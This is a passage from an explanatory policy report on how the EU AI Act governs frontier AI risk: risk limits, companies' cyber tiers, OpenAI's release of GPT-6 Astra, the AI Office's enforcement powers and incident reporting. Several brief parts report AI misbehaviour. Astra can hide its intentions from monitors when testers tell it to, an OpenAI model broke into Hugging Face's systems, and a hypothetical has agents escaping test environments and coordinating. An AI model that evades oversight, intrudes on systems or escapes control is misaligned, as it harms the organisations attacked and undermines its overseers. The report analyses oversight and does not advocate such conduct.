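The model's hacking skill is the same in every row. With a limit of €75 million, the provider can release the model only if the safeguards stop at least 62.5% of the added incidents. If the provider had chosen a limit of €150 million, it could release the model with the weaker safeguards. With a limit of €40 million, it could not release the model even with the stronger ones.

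A safety margin can change whether a risk is judged acceptable. Suppose tests suggest that the safeguards stop 75% of the added incidents, but the provider assumes they stop only 60%, to allow for workarounds its testers didn't think of. That leaves 1.6 added incidents and a loss of €80 million, just over the middle limit.

The Code doesn't require a provider to express its limit as a number, in euros or any other unit. A provider could instead decide that a certain tier is acceptable with certain safeguards. It would still be accepting some amount of harm, but without stating how much.

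### Forecasting the next tier

For every risk with tiers, the provider must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the provider must state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. Forecasts are useful because safeguards take time to build, and a company that expects to reach a tier in nine months should already be working on the safeguards for that tier.

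Suppose a provider's best model can handle two-hour hacking tasks, and its next risk tier starts at METR's eight-hour threshold. Reaching that tier would take two doublings in task length, which is a little over nine months at AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, or 16 months at its earlier estimate of eight. If the newer estimate is right, a provider that planned its safeguards around the older one would have them ready more than six months late.

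OpenAI's models scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 and 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and the company began planning as though each new model could reach "High", its second-highest rating. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High. By 7 August it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the top rating, "Critical".

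The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. It doesn't forecast when a model would reach the top cyber tier, although this became a possibility ten weeks later. The full version, which goes to the AI Office, may include a forecast, but the public can't check its accuracy.

### The cyber tiers of three companies

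OpenAI has two sets of cyber ratings. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI, has three tiers. The older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which remains the basis of the company's own policy, has two.

| Tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | What the model can do | Rating in the *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Give the help available from public sources, or material technical help to attackers who use known methods | None |
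| Tier 2 | Greatly help small organisations to scale up attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | High, in similar words |
| Tier 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | Critical, in almost identical words |

OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, but "many" and "hardened" leave a lot of room for judgement. METR's eight-hour tier is easier to test, but OpenAI's descriptions are closer to what people fear, since a model that solves eight-hour puzzles might still be unable to shut down a power station.

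The published tiers also appear to fall short of the Code in two places. Astra met the Critical definition, so it also met the definition of Tier 3, and the summary has no Tier 4. OpenAI's best model has therefore reached every published cyber tier, which leaves no next tier to forecast. For harmful manipulation, the summary describes OpenAI's approach as "exploratory" and defines no tiers, even though the Code requires them for every specified risk. Monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before it, as OpenAI argues, but monitoring is a safeguard and does not replace a limit. The full framework may fill both gaps.

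Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers cyber attacks as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and harmful manipulation. Its main thresholds are the Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added lower thresholds in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

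Anthropic has moved away from this kind of ladder. The first version of its policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, centres on a roadmap of safety work and on Risk Reports, with rules for outside review. Notes on the old safety levels are in an appendix. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

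A regulator can't rank models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by comparing their ratings, because each company writes its own definitions. "Critical" is a single rating at OpenAI but covers several thresholds at Google DeepMind. A case-by-case report like Anthropic's can take account of more evidence than a fixed tier, but makes it harder to tell whether the company has changed its standards between models.

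### GPT-6 Astra, a "Critical" model on general release

OpenAI first said that it could not rule out a Critical rating on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra met the threshold, mainly because the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later.

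OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it requires such safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". The framework is less absolute than Axios, which in December 2025 described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe.

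OpenAI's response was closer to a partial halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This complied with the framework only if OpenAI had by then specified what a Critical standard was. OpenAI also stated in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

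The company's case for the release is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It considers two ways in which Astra could cause severe harm: a criminal might use it, or the model might attack something without authorisation. For criminal use, OpenAI examined three kinds of disaster:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
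- an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars

OpenAI relies on several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs check conversations for signs of misuse. Another system monitors the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts. It reserves the most advanced hacking functions for vetted security professionals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit under ordinary access and 92% under the vetted programme.

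Four outside firms tried to get around the safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI itself found new methods of getting help with exploits and added protections against them. The company acknowledges that such methods probably exist for any model of this type, and that its monitoring may miss harmful actions or catch them too late. It also acknowledges that Astra can sometimes hide its intentions from the monitors when testers tell it to.

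The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, recommended treating the safeguards as sufficient, and senior management agreed. Their reasoning resembles the 75% row of the invented table, in which a dangerous model becomes acceptable because of the protections around it. But "sufficiently minimize" has no number, so an outsider can't tell how much remaining risk OpenAI accepted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, and so did not commit the company to much.

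OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. In the *Preparedness Framework*, it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition in the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would be severe only under the second definition.

### Should companies choose their own limits?

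The main objection to Commitment 4 is that the company that profits from a release also decides how much risk the public should bear. The people whose electricity would fail have no say in whether the limit is €40 million or €150 million. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers set their own limits under the Code, but replies that they must do so in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a model they are about to release. CSET sees this as an improvement on earlier practice, when almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk.

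A provider must finalise its framework, including its limits on acceptable risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Providers often have to notify the Commission before the main training run, so the first limits should usually exist before anyone knows how the model will perform. But a provider may update its framework later, and the Code's rules on updates don't expressly forbid loosening a limit after seeing the test results.

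The provider must record how and why it made each change, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of finalising it. OpenAI has also promised to publish material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. Such a record makes a convenient last-minute change embarrassing and gives the regulator something to question, but it doesn't prevent the change.

Companies can make large changes to their policies in public, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind. GovAI argued that, on balance, it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. GovAI's argument is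 persuasive as advice to a company, but it also strengthens the case against self-chosen limits. If companies give up limits that become too hard to keep, they will mostly be left with easy ones. Revisions can also make a policy stricter, as Google DeepMind's did in April.

Competition can also weaken the limits. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

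The invented estimate shows why a company might want such a clause. If a rival's unprotected model already causes six incidents a year, a second model with the same capabilities adds very few, so its provider could meet a limit on added harm with almost any safeguards. A limit on total harm would prevent this, but it would also penalise the second provider for harm caused by the first provider's model.

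The best reply to the objection is that the AI Office receives the provider's full framework and its reasons for each release, and can dispute them. But because the law sets no limit on acceptable risk, the Office has to show that the provider's reasoning is faulty or its safeguards are inadequate. That is easy if the provider has ignored its own risk tiers, but much harder if it has set them too high and followed them carefully.

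### Numerical limits and rare disasters

The state could instead set a numerical limit itself. Every provider would then face the same limit, so no company could gain an advantage by loosening its own, and elected governments would be accountable for the choice. These are good reasons for the state to set the limit, particularly for harms to people who never use the model.

It is difficult to find out whether a provider has met the limit. In the invented estimate, incidents average three a year with the better safeguards (two that would have happened anyway and one added) and four a year with the weaker ones. If incidents occur independently, there would still be four or more in 35% of years with the better safeguards, and three or fewer in 43% of years with the weaker ones. A regulator could therefore learn very little from one year's count about which safeguards the provider had.

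Limits on catastrophic risk are even harder to verify from experience. Suppose the law allowed a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a model causes a catastrophic attack. After ten years without one, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance was no higher than 26%. Confirming the legal limit with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, far longer than the model would stay in use.

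Providers would have to build the estimate from smaller parts that they can test, as in the hospital example, where the chance of a complete attack was the product of the chances of its three stages. Errors multiply too, so if a provider's figure for each stage is half the true one, its final estimate is an eighth of the true risk. A provider under commercial pressure could also choose the more favourable figure at each stage without stating anything clearly false.

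A legal limit of €75 million would stop the provider from choosing €150 million, but the provider itself would still report that its safeguards stop 75% of the added incidents. The regulator would have to test that figure or pay somebody independent to do so. The regulator might do better to define the limit as something a tester can check directly, such as a level of hacking skill and the safeguards required at that level. METR's draft and OpenAI's tiers both take this form. The state would then have to decide which skills and safeguards correspond to an acceptable amount of harm, using the same uncertain estimates that the companies use now.

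## How the AI Office checks an assessment and what it can order

A provider can release a model in the EU without the AI Office's permission, but the Office can question the decision. How well it can do this depends on what the provider sends it and on its powers to get more information.

### What the AI Office receives

Companies that signed the Code send the AI Office two main documents: the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report, which normally covers a single model. Under the Code, the Model Report contains:

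- a description of the model, how the provider trained it and how the provider expects people to use it
- the reasons for going ahead, and how the company made the decision
- the results of all evaluations that bear on systemic risk, with an account of how the testers ran and scored them
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each of these evaluations
- the safeguards and their limitations
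- any available reports from external evaluators, or a justification if there were none
- an outline of how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months

The random samples let the AI Office check the test runs behind a score. Suppose a provider reports that its model failed all 200 attempts to break into a practice network, but a faulty tool had spoiled 40% of the runs. Five random samples would include at least one spoiled run more than 90% of the time. If the fault had affected only 5% of the runs, the chance would fall to 23%. The Office can ask for more samples, and 50 would raise the chance to about 95%, though somebody would still have to read them and recognise the fault.

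The provider must deliver the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the provider must send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release and any news that affects the risks of other models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so with the longest delay, the full test results could have arrived as late as 24 September, after the public had been using the model for three weeks.

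The provider may redact text only where national security law requires it. An American company might, for example, have to black out test questions about nuclear weapons that its government has classified. External evaluators' reports can also be incomplete, because the provider has to respect existing confidentiality agreements. For its most capable models, the provider normally sends an updated report at least every six months, with a list of changes.

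The public sees much less than the AI Office, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, doesn't have to write a Model Report. It must still keep technical documentation, including a detailed description of its evaluations, and hand it over when the AI Office asks.

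### From a conversation to a fine

If the AI Office doubts an assessment, it has five main ways to respond. The European Commission takes the formal decisions.

| Response | When the Commission can use it | What it can obtain or order |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | At any time | Explanations and voluntary changes |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance, or when the Scientific Panel justifies a request for its own work | Existing documents and additional information |
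| Evaluation (Article 92) | After consulting the AI Board, if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level | Access to the model, including source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate", with a further condition for mitigation | Compliance with certain duties, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
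| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or fails to cooperate | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". The AI Office held them throughout the year before its enforcement powers began and planned to continue or intensify them afterwards. The Act also lets the Office open a "structured dialogue" before making a formal request.

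*Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires a formal request for information to state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate in sequence. The Commission is likely to use them that way, but the law doesn't always require it. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must find the available information insufficient before it evaluates a model to check a provider's compliance. If it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, it can go straight to an evaluation. An alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt one but isn't required.

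*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. Oddly, it leaves out Article 55, which requires providers to test for systemic risks and mitigate them. The Commission can require mitigation only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the article's only conditions for this are that it be necessary and appropriate.

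Suppose a provider spent two days testing its model's hacking skill when the work needed a month. Under a literal reading of Article 93, the Commission could take the model off the market but could not order the provider to repeat the test. In practice, the Commission could fine the provider for breaching Article 55 or carry out the test itself. A court would probably also ask why withdrawal was necessary if a milder step would have been enough.

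These orders are formally "requests" under Article 93, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, such as limiting its most advanced hacking functions to vetted customers. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make the commitments binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

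Taking a model off the EU market wouldn't stop all the harm it could do in the EU. A criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital, and the provider can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A restriction would work mainly by giving the provider a reason to improve its safeguards everywhere, since it would want its European customers back.

### How large a fine can be

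Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to all offences, from inadequate testing to refusing access for an evaluation. It is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover of €500 million or less.

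Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failing to supply information or access. Those figures resemble the ones in Article 99 for companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify AI products. The difference matters because a provider would be more tempted to refuse access if the fine for refusing were a third of the fine for the offence it was hiding.

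When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code. Before imposing the fine, it must send its preliminary findings to the provider and hear the provider's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A company may keep refusing to cooperate after a single fine. Many regulators can add a penalty for each day of delay. Article 101 includes "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for calculating the amount, but it doesn't expressly give the Commission the power to impose them. It would be legally safer for the Commission to fine the company again for refusing a new request.

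### Access to the model

The Act gives little detail on how an evaluation works. The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the enforcement powers did.

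To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies what the provider must make available, by what technical means and by when. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can go as far as the access the provider gives its own employees, and the wording of the regulation even leaves room for more. The following forms of access would each tell an evaluator something different about a model that can break into networks:

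- An API, the connection through which customers' software sends requests to the model, shows what an ordinary customer can do.
- Internal access can include versions that the company hasn't released, or that it runs without safeguards.
- With the weights (the model's parameters), an evaluator can train the refusals out of the model and measure the skill behind them, as a thief might.
- Source code and the computers that host the model show how the surrounding safeguards work, and whether the company has actually installed the ones in its Model Report.
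- The ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running could help evaluators find out whether the model suspects a test and whether this affects what it does.

The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on the Zero Energy range took a median of 42.6 hours. Twenty runs of that length would take about five weeks one after another, but less than two days in parallel. A provider that allowed only one run at a time could therefore make thorough testing impractical without refusing any request. To guard against this, the regulation forbids constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation.

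The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, if necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could see which weaknesses interested the evaluators, and prepare its defence or train the model to pass the same tests. But companies also use logs to catch intruders, and an evaluator with access to the weights is an attractive target for anyone who wants to steal the model. The Commission must therefore check an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

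### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose the experts through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, through EU procurement procedures, or directly from the Scientific Panel.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with the provider or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably wise, because people usually learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them. A ban on recent contracts could exclude many of the best evaluators.

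The provider can object to an expert, but its objection can end the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria. The Commission can also dismiss an expert if a change in their circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to keep information secure.

### Urgent orders

An evaluation can take weeks, and a dangerous model may do a lot of damage in that time. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find *prima facie*, meaning on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the law.

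Under the second condition, the Commission could not use this power against a model whose provider had followed every rule, even if the model turned out to be far more dangerous than anyone had foreseen. It would have to rely on its ordinary power to restrict the model under Article 93.

A provider might also challenge the interim power in court. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and Article 101 only requires the Commission to set detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that an interim order is a quick use of that power. If the court rejected that argument, a provider that had defied the order might escape a fine for doing so, because Article 101 doesn't list breach of an interim measure as an offence.

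### The provider's defence

When the Commission intends to fine a provider, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask for more time. Its answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus supporting evidence. The provider also receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts acting for the provider can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, as long as they don't share its contents with the provider. These access rules matter because part of the case may come from a rival's confidential test results.

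The Commission generally has five years from the end of an offence to impose a fine. A request for information, a request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten. Time spent in court doesn't count towards these limits. The Commission can therefore begin with a structured dialogue without losing the chance to impose a fine later.

If the AI Office finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments or turns out to have supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

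### The dispute over Claude Mythos

The AI Office first had serious difficulty getting access to a model before it had the power to compel anyone to provide it. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, only to selected organisations, which did not include the EU's institutions.

Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a committee of the European Parliament on 6 May 2026 that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access to the model, but that her office had concluded it had "significant capabilities". Around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, responded that once the powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it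 got access if it needed it. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes these events.

OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own new model, which could find and exploit software flaws. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, presented the offer as a way to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves. The offer also made OpenAI look helpful when its main rival did not. Such voluntary access is useful, but the company chooses the model, the date and the terms.

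ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a later version, by 10 September and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, while Euronews's *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports a three-month delay. Both can be right, because the talks began over the first Mythos model and Euronews counts from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners.

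ENISA got access less than six weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. The timing suggests that the prospect of compulsion may have helped, but there is no public evidence that the Commission used Article 92. ENISA helps Europe defend its networks and doesn't enforce the AI Act, so its tests can't replace an evaluation of whether Anthropic has met its legal duties.

### The first requests for information

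The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler adds that each request was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The Commission sent separate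 requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

Only some developers of the most advanced models received the security questions. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others. She didn't name the recipients.

In competition law, a company can decline to answer a "simple request" without being fined, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The Commission can then issue a formal decision that makes a reply compulsory. Euractiv describes a similar process for the AI Office, in which a company risks a fine for not replying only after a second request. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so the Commission seems to have chosen the gentler procedure itself.

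In October, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", the same subjects as in August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation over the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

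The Commission had asked both companies for more information by late November. According to Uuk, who summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are narrower than the August ones, and the answers are easier to check, because it is usually easier to show that an incident count is wrong than that a description of a security policy is.

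So far, the Commission has disclosed requests for information, but it doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", which fall between ordinary external evaluations and official ones. In these, independent evaluators work with a provider over an extended period, with access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the Office invited experts to submit proposals for an online workshop in January 2027.

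An embedded evaluator could follow a model's development, read the records of how staff use it internally and notice that a safeguard described in the Model Report has stopped working, while an evaluator who visits for a month sees the model that the company has chosen to present. The Office's questions for the workshop include whether embedded evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods.

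Long stays can also make evaluators depend on the goodwill of the people they are judging, or hope to work for them later. The Office suggests that experts consider rotating individual evaluators and requiring a cooling-off period. It also asks when a company may delay or redact the evaluators' findings, and whether a report should disclose that a redaction affects its conclusions. Without rules on redaction, a company could remove the decisive evidence and leave readers unable to check the conclusion.

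Providers must use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate their models, so if embedded evaluation became normal practice, a company that refused it would find its own methods harder to defend. The workshop itself won't create a new legal duty.

### How many people does the work need?

Two reports from July 2026 give different figures for the AI Office's staff. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies.

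The two figures are compatible because the first is the size of one unit and the second is an increase in the whole Office, but it's unclear how far they overlap. The unit would have 74 people if the 38 were all new and all joined it, but its size would still be in the thirties if McNeil was describing roughly the same team.

Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even 74 staff would be less than half that number. The comparison is rough, because supervision includes more than evaluating the most advanced models, and the Office has several years to grow. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups also warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources didn't match its tasks.

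Suppose ten providers each release two new models a year, and the AI Office wants to repeat the main tests for all four specified risks. If testing each risk takes five people 20 working days, each model would take 400 working days and all 20 models would take 8,000. A unit of 36 people, each working 220 days a year, would have 7,920 working days, which is nearly enough if it did nothing else, such as reading Model Reports, answering companies' questions or investigating incidents. With 74 people, the tests would take about half of the unit's time.

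The AI Office will therefore have to choose which models to examine, and it will need outside experts for much of the testing. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The Office has appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, to support its testing work. The European Commission announced in August that the Office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on the models. An employee's tip that a test was rigged could save the Office weeks of misdirected investigation.

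### Talking first or compelling first

The Commission has good reasons to start with dialogue. An engineer may be able to answer a question in an hour that a lawyer would take a month to answer in writing, and a small office can't fight several of the world's richest companies in court at once. Many of the requirements are also new. If a provider has misunderstood what counts as adequate elicitation, a conversation can correct this before the next release, whereas a fine would come long afterwards. Companies may also volunteer more about their failures if they don't expect every admission to be used against them.

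Dialogue works less well when the company has a reason to wait. The talks over Mythos took five months. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles in slightly less than five months. An authority that negotiates this slowly may not get to test a model until a better one is about to replace it.

Critics also say that regulators rely too much on companies' own announcements. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (quoted by The Next Web). In a November open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed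 out that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the means to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as an example. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but in Christoph's view they persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously. The comparison is limited because the team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience with competition law.

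The argument for using compulsory powers early is strongest for information and access. Requests require relatively few resources from the AI Office, do not harm a company that has done its tests properly, and can run alongside friendly talks. If every provider of a systemic-risk model received the same questions each year, a request would no longer imply suspicion, and the Office could compare the answers. The August requests fell short of this because the Commission left out some companies it already knew well.

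The Commission has reason to insist on strong evidence before it restricts a model, because a mistake would deprive hospitals and software makers of a tool they use for defence. But it can't get that evidence just by talking to the company if the company controls every test, so caution about restrictions is a reason to begin evaluations early.

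## Incidents, and models used before release

A provider that releases a model is predicting how often the model will cause harm and how well the safeguards will work, and incidents test those predictions. Suppose a provider accepts the risk of losing control of its agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) because it estimates that an agent will escape from its test environment in one run out of 10,000. If an agent escapes during the next 2,000 runs, the estimate could still be right, because at that rate there is an 18% chance of at least one escape. Two escapes would be much harder to explain, since the chance of at least two is less than 2%.

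These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the agents can communicate, one escape may lead to hundreds more, and the provider can't correct its assessment just by changing its estimate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. An incident can therefore reveal a danger that the provider's scenarios left out.

Under the Code, a provider may have to repeat its assessment after a serious incident or a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act itself never mentions near misses. Providers who sign the Code must learn from them, but the duty to report applies to serious incidents.

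### The definition and the deadlines

Article 3(49) of the Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
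- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers only the incident reports that providers of high-risk AI products, such as recruitment software, make under a different article.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Where the Act requires reporting "without undue delay", the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, specifies a number of days.

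| What the model led to | Initial report due within | Does Article 3(49) list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Not by name |
| A death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

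The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model played a part in the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the provider can't wait for proof. The provider may report late only in "exceptional circumstances".

Suppose criminals use a model to encrypt a hospital's records on 1 March, and a patient dies in an ambulance diverted to a more distant hospital. The first hospital restores its records from backups, so the two-day deadline for irreversible disruption doesn't apply. On 20 March, the provider discovers that the attackers used its model. It then has until 25 March to report the cyberattack and until 30 March to report the death, which the model indirectly led to.

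In the initial report, the provider gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of the model's role. The provider also describes what it has done or will do in response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. It can send an analysis of the root cause later, along with any related patterns, such as a series of near misses. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

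In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for a company not to report, although a report may still lead to difficult questions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

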